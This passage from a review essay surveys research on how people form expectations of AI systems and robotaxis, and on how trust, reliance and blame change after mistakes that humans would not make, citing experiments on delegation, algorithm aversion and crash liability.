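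Even the "reasonable" mistakes were fairly odd. The median rater thought a reasonable human would have a 13% to 24.5% chance of making them, compared with 0.5% to 12% for the others. The experiment might have found a larger effect if it had compared the odder mistakes with ordinary human misunderstandings.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that Dewey's stranger answers misled people about it, because most of its answers are very useful. Most are, but participants had seen only five answers, two of them useless, and could not know how typical those were.

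### One ability or many?

People will project a single mistake onto everything a machine does only if they think its abilities are correlated. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to the other person's on each topic.

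Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3 points out of 12, and the other person to beat them by 0.8. The rest were told the true scores after every set. They learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but still expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, when the correlations were in fact similar. After 16 rounds of feedback, they still underestimated the AI on its best topics and overestimated it on its worst.

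When participants judged another person, they seemed to start from their own abilities and sense of which questions were hard. They did this much less when judging the AI. People may therefore project onto AI what is hard for people in general, rather than what is hard for them personally. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people projected their own choices onto AI about as much as onto other people, but its participants predicted which option an AI would choose, not whether it would get an answer right.

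People don't generalise from every answer, though. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get one question right, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, has little effect on what people expect of its arithmetic.

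Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. The predicted chance was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to. This fits projection well, although they warn that such examples don't hold universally.

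They also give an example of how a better model can produce worse results. In it, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler, single-variable kind. People who see the limits of the first will use it only for arithmetic, which it always gets right. People who see the second solve a multivariable problem will trust it with all of calculus, so it will make more mistakes in use even though it can do more.

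Similarly, people saw Llama 2, a 2023 model, answer an economics question correctly. This made them more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how often expectations would match results, using their trained predictor in place of people. GPT-4 did best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when mistakes were weighted heavily enough to represent a user who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer. They attribute this to GPT-4's successes making people overconfident. But the scores with heavily weighted mistakes ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so that ranking is uncertain.

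### How much depends on ChatGPT 3.5?

The flat pattern of failures came from one old model, and not all models of the time shared it. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the problems to GPT-4, which got about 98% of the easiest ones right and did only slightly worse on the harder ones. The success rate of Bard, then Google's chatbot, fell by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem. Participants had expected almost exactly this decline from ChatGPT, so if they had been judging Bard, they would have been right about the effect of difficulty but too optimistic about its overall success rate.

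The delegation experiment depended on an AI that failed a third of grade-school problems. A current model would solve nearly all of them, so the best choice would be to give it every problem. The finding that people expect a chatbot to struggle with what humans find hard doesn't depend on how well ChatGPT 3.5 performed, and neither does the Dewey experiment, which used a different system. But people's expectations may have changed since 2023 and 2024, as they have become more used to AI.

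Later studies suggest that human difficulty is still an unreliable guide to where models fail. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models, up to GPT-5, on questions whose difficulty had been measured with real test-takers. The questions came from medical, English and American college-entrance exams. Many that were hard for students were trivial for the models. The models' own estimates of difficulty had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real figures, and their actual mistakes matched human difficulty even less closely.

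*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between how hard questions were for models and human-based measures of difficulty on most of its question sets. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that disagreement between human markers did not predict where models would mark schoolchildren's short answers badly. Human markers often disagree because a question is ambiguous, whereas a model may misjudge an answer because of a child's spelling.

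In some fields, human difficulty is a better guide. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between how hard people rated competition maths problems and how often models solved them, so someone who expects a model to do worse on harder problems of this kind will usually be right, with plenty of exceptions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites studies in which models preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though the degree varied widely between subjects and tests. No single value can describe how misleading projection is, so it has to be checked for each kind of task.

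### Is projection irrational?

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error, because a new user has very little information about a machine and a lifetime of experience with people. Ignoring human difficulty and learning about each task separately would avoid false conclusions, but it could take so long that the user misses out on a useful tool.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a user has to learn how reliable a machine is on each kind of task. This learning is slow when there are many kinds of task and reliability varies sharply between similar ones.

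The paper also gives a reason, unrelated to projection, to reject a machine with hidden weak spots. In its example, a bridge alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing covers 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. If they can't tell the spans apart and won't accept an average above 6 metres, they are right to stay off the bridge, even though the published average looks acceptable. If they could see which spans were short, they could use those and avoid the rest.

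A first-time robotaxi passenger is in much the same position as someone who can't tell the spans apart. If the car drives through a row of cones, the passenger can sensibly get out and worry about its driving in general. A regulator has much less reason to guess, because it can look up how often the fleet crashes in ordinary traffic and ask the company to test it separately at road closures.

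## Do people actually trust a system less after such mistakes?

Someone who takes a mistake on an easy task as a sign of incompetence won't necessarily trust the system less overall, or stop using it. To test whether such mistakes have these effects, researchers have to hold the number of errors fixed and change only which tasks they occur on. Otherwise, a drop in trust might reflect how often the system was wrong. The few experiments that do this have produced conflicting results.

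### An aid that missed the obvious targets

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked people to look for targets with help from an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed some targets, either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. People whose aid had missed easy targets trusted it less on the difficult trials, and disagreed with it more often, than people whose aid had missed difficult ones. Yet the aid that missed only easy targets was the better one on difficult trials, where people most needed help, because it missed nothing there. The people who used it also began reporting targets on weaker evidence, and their overall performance suffered.

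In the second experiment, some aids erred only on difficult trials and others on both easy and difficult ones, either by missing targets or by raising false alarms. Errors on easy trials again damaged trust more, and misses and false alarms had similar effects.

This is good evidence that mistakes on easy tasks can make people reject sound advice on hard ones. But the aid did one narrow job that its users were also doing, so they could quickly check its easy answers. A robotaxi passenger can quickly tell whether the car has handled a row of cones correctly, but can't check most of its decisions that way.

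### Laptops and jackets

Papenmeier and colleagues showed people 30 sentences that shoppers had written about either a laptop or a jacket, each labelled as one or the other. Ten were easy, such as one that asked for lots of pockets and a hood, and everyone in an earlier group had classified them correctly. Ten were difficult, and about 70% to 80% of that group had been right. The last ten were practically impossible, such as one whose writer planned to buy "a new cheap one", and the earlier group had done little better than chance.

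The researchers invented the classifiers' labels. Three imaginary classifiers each made eight mistakes, so all were 73% accurate, but one made mistakes only on easy sentences, one only on difficult sentences and one only on impossible sentences. Of the 225 participants, 45 saw each of these three classifiers, and the other 90 saw classifiers that made no mistakes.

Participants accepted or rejected each label, then estimated how many had been right. They estimated 66% accuracy when the mistakes were on easy sentences and 78% when the mistakes were on impossible ones. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of labels out of 30.

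| Where the eight mistakes fell | Labels people rejected | Labels they later thought were wrong | Perceived accuracy | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 10.8 | 10.2 | 66% | 5.3 |
| Difficult sentences | 6.3 | 8.1 | 73% | 5.5 |
| Impossible sentences | 4.2 | 6.6 | 78% | 5.9 |

The simplest explanation is that people noticed more of the easy mistakes. They rejected almost all of the eight easy mistakes, plus a few correct labels on ambiguous sentences. When the mistakes were on impossible sentences, people accepted two-thirds of the labels on those sentences, although only two of the ten were correct. Several participants said they had accepted the label when in doubt.

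Once people had noticed an easy mistake, they don't seem to have given it any extra weight. People who saw easy mistakes remembered slightly fewer wrong labels than they had rejected, while the other two groups remembered about two more. These results don't really support Papenmeier and colleagues' suggestion that obvious mistakes also come to mind more easily afterwards, and so weigh more heavily in people's judgement.

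Participants rated the classifier that failed on easy sentences 5.3 out of 7, which was not significantly worse than the 5.5 for the one that failed on difficult sentences. Nobody told them that a machine had produced the labels, so the experiment can't show how people react to machines in particular. It also measured perceived accuracy rather than trust, although *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) treats perceived accuracy as an indirect measure of trust.

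### Bidding for a chance to use the tool

In their diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy tasks to reduce trust more. The 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. They were in six groups, which differed in whether the tool got one, three or five diagrams wrong and whether those were the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants guessed whether the tool would succeed before seeing each result, and saw a summary of its results at the end.

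For each of eight new diagrams, they could then bid for the chance to use the tool with instructions they wrote themselves. They would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, not their bid, to use the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time should bid 30 cents, because any other bid risks either paying more than 30 cents or missing a price below it.

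People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents). The paper gives the difference as one cent after rounding (p = 0.161).

A small effect could still exist. The researchers planned the experiment to detect a difference of about five cents. Its result is compatible with errors on easy diagrams lowering bids by up to roughly three cents or raising them by up to one cent. Two extra errors in ten lowered bids by only two or three cents, so errors on easy diagrams could lower bids as much as two additional errors did without the experiment detecting it.

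Bids were also an insensitive measure. Lowering the tool's success rate in the demonstration from 90% to 50% reduced bids only from 27 to 21 cents. For someone who is neutral about risk, those bids correspond to expected success rates of 54% and 42%. People may have doubted their own instructions as well as the tool. With such a small change in bids, the effect of a subtler difference between two patterns of error would be hard to detect.

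An average can also hide changes in how people use a tool. Someone who noticed that it failed only on simple diagrams might sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones. Their average bid might stay the same, even though the pattern of errors had affected every choice.

Anthis and colleagues also tested whether errors on easy diagrams were at least as bad as two extra errors on hard ones, allowing a margin of five cents. One of the two tests passed and the other narrowly failed. Neither result means much, because the margin was larger than the effect of two extra errors. A tool could pass even if people didn't care where its errors fell.

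### The small effects on expectations and on one subgroup

Before and after the task, participants also rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Their ratings fell by 0.09 points more after errors on easy diagrams (p = 0.036). That p-value matches a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This supplementary measure covered AI in general rather than this tool, so the result is at most a hint that errors on easy diagrams lower expectations a little.

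An exploratory analysis found a much larger effect among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After five errors, they bid roughly ten cents more if the errors had been on hard diagrams, judging from the reported statistics. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. Human projection would explain this, since it should be strongest in people who know little about AI.

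The subgroup result deserves much less weight than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. It appeared only after five errors, and the researchers found it while making dozens of comparisons, although they corrected for that. Each of the six groups had about 96 people, and this analysis split each group into three. Yet the reported uncertainty was about as small as for the main comparisons, which involved far more people. That could happen if the analysis treated each person's eight bids as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. A new experiment with enough people who know little about AI could settle the question.

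### Why might the results differ?

Much of the disagreement is probably due to how noticeable the errors were. In the laptop experiment, people had to spot the mistakes themselves, and they missed many of those on ambiguous sentences. In the diagram experiment, they saw what the tool should have drawn, what it did draw and a summary of its error rate. They could therefore know how many errors it had made, whether the tasks were easy or hard, and the extra penalty for errors on easy tasks mostly disappeared.

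If this is right, non-humanlike blunders may reduce trust in a system partly because witnesses can recognise them. People can see without technical knowledge that a car shouldn't be between those cones, but a passenger might never realise that the same car had braked a third of a second late.

The gap in difficulty between the easy and hard tasks also matters. About half the people who tried the impossible sentences failed. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex in the demonstration had seven boxes and a fork. Most adults could presumably copy either one, so failures on both may have looked like non-humanlike blunders. If so, the experiment compared two degrees of oddness and found little difference.

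Anthis and colleagues offer another explanation, based on two properties of a tool's error pattern. The pattern has alignment if it matches what the user expected, as when the tool fails on complex diagrams and succeeds on simple ones. It has clarity if the user can confidently tell where the tool will succeed. A tool that fails only on simple diagrams lacks alignment but can still have high clarity, because the rule is easy to learn. In the experiment, the diagrams came roughly in order from easiest to hardest, or the reverse, so that participants could spot the pattern.

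If people need clarity, errors on simple diagrams should do little harm to trust once users learn the rule, while random errors should do more. Anthis and colleagues expect this but haven't tested it. Their experiment varied only alignment, so the result fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it.

Other research shows that people can learn to work with strange errors. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers rigged an AI to fail under arbitrary conditions. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. No human soldier would do that, but players who worked out the rule could lure the enemies elsewhere and keep using the AI.

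Learning when a system fails is much harder if nothing obvious sets its errors apart. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people used an AI assistant to judge whether blood vessels in videos were flowing or stalled. Afterwards, 72% said they didn't know, or weren't sure they knew, what types of errors the assistant made. The researchers had tuned two versions to err more on one kind of vessel than the other, but only 9 of the 33 people who used those versions and answered the question identified which kind. Even a correct understanding may not last, since an update can change where a system fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore proposes that developers keep new versions compatible with what users have learned to expect.

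A clear division between tasks may even reverse the effect. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people play a farmer who predicts how much water two fictional crops need. For one crop, they got a simple rule that made them fairly accurate, and for the other they had to work out a rule from limited experience. They could delegate either prediction to an AI.

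When the AI made systematic errors on the easy crop, people could become more willing to use it for the hard one, where it still made the best possible predictions. When it made errors on the hard crop, they became less willing to use it for the easy one. Both reactions were mistaken because the crops were unrelated.

This is almost the opposite of what happened with the target-spotting aid. One possible reason is that the two crops were separate tasks, so an AI that was bad at one could look like a specialist in the other. Easy and difficult targets were part of the same task, and people may have thought that an aid that missed obvious targets could not find faint ones.

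### Beliefs, choices and stakes

Perhaps blunders change people's beliefs about a system more than their behavior. The diagram experiment is weak evidence for this, because its effect on expectations was only borderline. But in the parenting-chatbot experiment, odder mistakes reduced both trust and the share of people who chose the chatbot.

Trust and reliance usually go together. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's interactions with an AI assistant by how much they said they trusted it and found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and accepting its help. Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between individuals, so the link for any one person is probably weaker.

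People can keep using a tool after a serious failure if they find it valuable enough. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes Rhonda, whose chatbot failed to produce a presentation ten hours before she was due to meet investors. She had to make it herself, but she kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in much more important ways, including leaving a religious cult. Another participant said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." The interviews were with people who felt that AI had given them more control over their lives, so they can't establish how common it is to keep using a tool after a serious failure.

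In the diagram experiment, a failed diagram cost at most 50 cents, and nobody had to worry about what else the tool might get wrong. People might react much more strongly to an odd mistake by a machine that could kill them, but no high-stakes experiment has tested this while holding the number of errors fixed.

Most studies of serious errors vary how much harm the error causes without specifying how strange it is. The University at Buffalo (2025) reported an experiment in which more than 300 working adults imagined relying on AI for decisions at work. Trust fell sharply after major errors, even when the researchers had described the AI as highly competent, but people were more forgiving of minor ones. A major error can be humanlike, so this experiment doesn't show that strangeness affects trust.

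The difficulty of a task may also affect how trust recovers. *When To Seek Help* (2024) modelled how people's trust changed as they supervised an autonomous system. Failures lowered trust on both simple and complex tasks. After a success on a complex task, low trust became high with an estimated probability of 0.64, but after a success on a simple task it stayed low. By that estimate, a system that loses trust by failing at an easy task can't regain it by succeeding at the next easy one. The model has only two levels of trust, high and low, so it can't represent a gradual recovery.

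### Is this just algorithm aversion?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm more readily than a person after seeing them make mistakes. It differs from losing more trust over non-humanlike mistakes, because people could show strong algorithm aversion while judging all machine errors equally harshly, strange or not. Testing the effect of non-humanlike blunders therefore requires comparing different errors by the same machine, rather than comparing a machine with a person as tests of algorithm aversion do.

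The best-known evidence comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants had gone on to do. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 applicants, some got feedback on their own predictions, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more applicants.

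People would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model's predictions, compared with $1.38 by choosing their own, but those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even they generally chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one experiment this difference was not statistically significant. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human err significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

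These were ordinary forecasting errors. The model might predict the 60th percentile for a student who ended up in the 40th, a mistake a person could easily make too. The experiments therefore show that people can lose confidence in a machine over ordinary errors, but they can't show whether bizarre errors make the loss worse.

Later research has found the same reaction, but it depends on the circumstances. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a scheduling task in which people trusted human and computer advisers equally at first, then got bad advice halfway through. Use of the computer then fell from 70% to less than 45%, while reliance on the human fell by only about 5%.

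Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested whether people judge mistakes more harshly when the method is new. Nearly 600 people read about an admissions officer or an algorithm at a fictional college that had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. When the college normally used human officers, people rated the algorithm's failure 5.01 out of 6 for seriousness and concern, and the officer's identical failure 4.23. When it normally used algorithms, the ratings were 4.91 for the algorithm and 4.60 for the officer, a gap less than half as large. Algorithm aversion may therefore fade as machines become familiar, though imagining a college where algorithms are normal is different from growing up with them.

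The average bias against AI is fairly small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person judging the AI would be less favourable than one judging the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% with no bias. The review covers reactions to AI in general, including before it has made any error. They conclude that resistance often depends on how researchers study it.

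Sometimes people are too forgiving of machines. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it. Such deference could let even an odd mistake stand if the person checking assumes the machine used information they don't have.

Algorithm aversion and the reaction to blunders may still share a cause. In two forecasting experiments that *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) summarises, people turned against an AI when its error was larger than they would have expected from a human forecaster, but not when it was only larger than they had expected from the AI. If people also compare AI with humans on other tasks, a blunder on a task that humans find easy should be especially damaging, because people expect a human to make almost no error there.

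People also generalise an AI's mistake to other AI systems more than they generalise a comparable human mistake to other people, according to *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, which reports four experiments. This seems to be because they think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. One company's blunder could therefore reduce trust in its competitors, even if their software doesn't share the fault.

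### Fewer errors, but worse ones

People have views about how machines fail before they see one fail. Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022), in *To Err is (Not) Human*, showed people two graphs of errors and asked which was more typical of a machine. One graph had more errors, most of them minor. The other had fewer, with severe errors about as common as minor ones. Most people thought the second was more typical of a robot surgeon, and another group thought the same of a driverless car. Escoe and colleagues suggest that people think AI can't tell a small error from a terrible one, and so is equally likely to make either.

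The graphs on offer limit what this shows. Every graph with fewer errors also had a higher share of severe ones, so nobody could answer that a machine would make fewer errors of every kind. Someone who was sure only that machines err less often would have picked the same graph as someone who feared machines' worst mistakes.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that the fear affects choices. People were more averse to using AI to deliver an expensive package than a cheap one. They also preferred a human to an AI for emergency appendix surgery, where severe errors were possible, but had no preference for an X-ray, where only minor errors were possible. Surgery differs from an X-ray in many other ways, so the possibility of severe errors may not be the only reason people preferred a human for it.

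If people already expect machines to make rare but terrible mistakes, they distrust them somewhat before any blunder happens. A report of a robotaxi dragging someone may then confirm their fears, and they may lose less trust than people who expected the car to be nearly perfect. But the report could also make a vague fear much more vivid. To tell these effects apart, experiments would have to measure people's expectations first. They would also have to vary severity and strangeness separately, since dragging a person under a car is both severe and strange.

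## How does the public judge a crash that a human would have avoided?

Few people have watched a robotaxi make a mistake, so most judge the cars by what they read about crashes. Koopman predicts that readers will ask whether they would have avoided the crash themselves. If they think they would have, the company would lose their trust, however many other crashes its cars have prevented. He thinks robotaxi companies have brought this on themselves by advertising their cars as safer than human drivers. This is a statistical claim, but the public applies it to each crash they read about.

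This prediction combines three claims that researchers can test separately: people compare the car with themselves, they overrate their own driving, and they give the company almost no credit for prevented crashes.

### Do people compare the car with themselves?

People think well of their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do, and the median answer was 66%. That doesn't prove people overrate themselves, because most drivers really are safer than average if a reckless minority causes a large share of crashes. The scale also didn't let respondents say they were worse than average.

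A second survey fixed both problems by asking 896 people what share of American drivers they were safer than. Half answered 76% or more, which can't be right, since only a quarter of drivers can be safer than three-quarters of drivers. One in 20 claimed to be the best driver in the country, according to Bonnefon's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* Gaskell's *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Harvard study in which about 77% of participants also rated themselves above autonomous vehicles.

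Shariff and colleagues also asked participants how safe a ride would have to be before they accepted it. Half answered for a self-driving car and half for a human ride-hailing driver. In the first survey, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who rated their own driving highly demanded more safety, which is consistent with their comparing the car's driving with their own.

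But some people may choose high numbers on any scale from 0 to 100, which would produce the same pattern. The second survey was also confusing because its example described cars that were 10% or 50% safer than the average person, but participants had to answer with the share of drivers the car should be safer than.

In a better test, Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves, using driving as one example. On average, these participants rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% for the others. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. Across the whole experiment, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

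This counts against the claim that people set their standard for the car by their own ability. They may instead judge it by how well they think a machine should drive. However, the experiment was about accepting a ride, while Koopman's prediction is about reacting to a particular crash. Someone who admits to being a mediocre driver can still be sure they wouldn't drive between a row of cones.

Nearly every reader who thinks they would have avoided a non-humanlike blunder is right, so the prediction for these blunders doesn't depend on people overrating themselves. Overconfidence matters more in a crash like the one in Santa Monica. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver also hits the child, but many readers will believe they would have stopped. If so, people may condemn humanlike crashes almost as readily as blunders, because they don't recognise them as humanlike.

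### Imagining a different outcome

In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 2,700 people about accidents in which another driver was at fault. When the blameless vehicle was driverless, participants paid more attention to it and thought more about how it could have avoided the accident or reduced the damage. They also judged its maker more liable than either a blameless human driver or the maker of that driver's car.

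This supports Koopman's view that people judge a crash by whether the car could have avoided it. But people who say a crash was avoidable may mean that a human driver would have avoided it, or only that a better machine would have. Someone could think a robotaxi should have braked within a tenth of a second while knowing that no person could react that fast.

Jurors may apply the same reasoning. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, conclude that manufacturers are right to worry that juries may hold them liable for crashes they did not cause, on the grounds that the car could have prevented them. The first part of the Cruise crash was of this kind, since the Nissan's driver hit the woman before the Cruise car did.

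### Who gets the blame?

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) came closest to testing how people react to non-humanlike blunders. In the larger of its two studies, 317 people each read five stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. The driver was a human for some participants and a machine for others. Each participant read about only one type of situation, which was simple, complex or novel. Most people would usually handle the simple situations without a mistake. The novel ones included having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

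Average blame per story was 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. People therefore assigned the most blame to mistakes on tasks that are easy for humans, as Koopman would expect, but they did the same for human drivers.

Machines got more blame than humans overall, but the gap appeared in novel and complex situations, and the result for simple ones was inconclusive. If people were especially shocked when a machine failed at something easy, the gap should have been widest in simple situations. However, both kinds of driver already got a lot of blame in those situations, which left less room for a difference.

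Blame is also a poor measure of trust. In the same study, participants' trust in driverless cars explained less than 3% of the variation in how much they blamed the cars. Even equal blame can have different consequences. Readers blame a person who drives into a closed lane, but when a robotaxi does it, they may blame the company and every car that runs the same software.

A well-known set of experiments seems to contradict Koopman. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a supervisor who could override it. Each could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver failed to swerve around a pedestrian, the supervisor failed to step in, and the pedestrian died. When one was human and the other a machine, people held the human more responsible. The difference was about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies, but only 2.6 points in the fifth,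 which used realistic newspaper articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans.

This result applies to cars that a human and a machine control together, so it doesn't refute Koopman's prediction. A robotaxi has no human driver to share the blame. In the second study, people rated the machine's responsibility at 75.6 when the car was fully automated, 59.5 when a human supervised the machine, and 48.5 when the machine supervised a human.

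Awad and colleagues also tested a crash in which a human was steering safely past a pedestrian when the machine took over and swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the machine heavily, but they blamed a human supervisor about as much for doing the same thing. In the first study, people gave the supervisor that swerved about 83 points of blame and the main driver about 19, with no reliable difference between humans and machines. As in the study by Franklin and colleagues, the kind of mistake mattered much more than whether a human or a machine made it.

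Even when the driver and the automation share control, the evidence on whom people blame is mixed. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that the automation had made it harder for the driver to take over. But the Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes a study with the opposite result.

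Studies of fully driverless cars agree more closely. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people put little blame on the car's user and a lot on its manufacturer and the government. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) found that people blamed a driverless car more than a human driver in five of six otherwise identical scenarios, but much less in the sixth. The researchers think the judgement depends on what people believe such a car can do.

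Legal training doesn't seem to remove the difference. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich found that judges rated identical injuries as more serious when a driverless car had caused them.

### Do prevented crashes earn any credit?

To show how little the total number of deaths might matter to the public, Koopman imagines that robotaxis cut road deaths from 40,000 to 40, but that all 40 are horrific and no human driver would have caused any of them. He allows that the benefit might be large enough for people to accept those deaths. He also thinks the public may become more forgiving if robotaxis prove to be 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers, as measured by fatal crashes. He is therefore making a claim about the next several years, while the evidence on deaths is thin.

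The public gives robotaxis little credit for saving lives, partly because nobody knows whom they have saved. In Bonnefon's example, human drivers kill seven people over a billion miles and driverless cars would kill five. Some of those five might have survived with a human at the wheel. Reporters can interview the victims' families, but they can't identify the people who are alive because the cars were safer.

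People give self-driving cars credit for safety when researchers ask them in advance. In surveys by Shariff and colleagues, more people said they would accept a ride as the car became safer. MacTech (2018) reports a study in which the public would accept self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. By Waymo's figures, its cars have passed that level for serious crashes, but this has not been shown for deaths.

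Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who campaigns for driverless cars, writes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that strong safety data hasn't led to more public trust. Perhaps people haven't heard the figures, or don't believe a company's account of its own record. The safety level they name in a survey may also have little to do with how they react to a crash.

Slotkin's own experience supports the last explanation. In January 2026, he was in a Waymo car that stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there after the light turned green. He had defended the cars' safety record in the *New York Times* a month earlier, but in the back seat he didn't think of the statistics at all and wondered whether he had been too certain.

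People may accept more risk to avoid harm from something that is supposed to protect them, a reaction known as betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants chose between two vaccines. The first had a 2% chance of not working, while the second had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants preferred the first, although it would leave about twice as many people unprotected. Robotaxi companies that promise safety may provoke the same reaction when one of their cars runs someone over.

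Airbags show that a safety device can stay in use even after it has killed people. As Slotkin recounts, early airbags inflated so forcefully that they sometimes killed people in low-speed crashes, most often children and small adults. Regulators kept airbags and let manufacturers reduce the force. The comparison isn't exact, because an airbag doesn't replace a driver and nobody can think they would have done its job better.

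The claim that people give no credit for prevented crashes is therefore too strong as a description of what they say before a crash, but it could still be true of what they feel after one. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same blunder and varying only the fleet's safety record. If Koopman is right, a record of 90% fewer serious crashes should hardly soften people's reactions.

### Accidents as signals

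In *Perception of risk* (1987), the American psychologist Paul Slovic explained strong reactions to small accidents differently, arguing that people treat an accident as a signal of what else might go wrong. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar and people think they understand them. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic-engineering laboratory can have huge social consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it greatly increased opposition to nuclear power.

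Slovic's account and Koopman's both predict a strong reaction to the Cruise crash. Readers knew they wouldn't have dragged the woman, and they could wonder what else the car might fail to notice. But the two accounts' predictions would differ if, for example, a robotaxi hit a parked car because of mud on a sensor. An attentive driver would have avoided the crash, so Koopman's account predicts that readers would judge the company harshly. Slovic's predicts less alarm, because the cause is easy to understand and fix.

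In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a third of the city, and Waymo's cars asked remote staff for confirmation faster than the staff could respond. Several cars stopped at the same dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking while human drivers honked and went around them. According to Slotkin, Waymo later reported that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash or an injury. But videos of the stalled cars spread, a city supervisor called for a hearing, and some safety experts took the stalls as a warning that the technology might not be ready. Koopman's test for crashes doesn't apply here because nothing crashed, but the idea of a signal does.

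Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that a hazard interacts with psychological, social and cultural processes that can amplify or weaken the public's response. They were trying to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern. Strange failures by autonomous cars could get more attention partly because they are easier to film. People can easily film a stationary car with flashing lights, for example, but a car that brakes slightly too late may leave nothing to show.

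### What surveys found after real crashes

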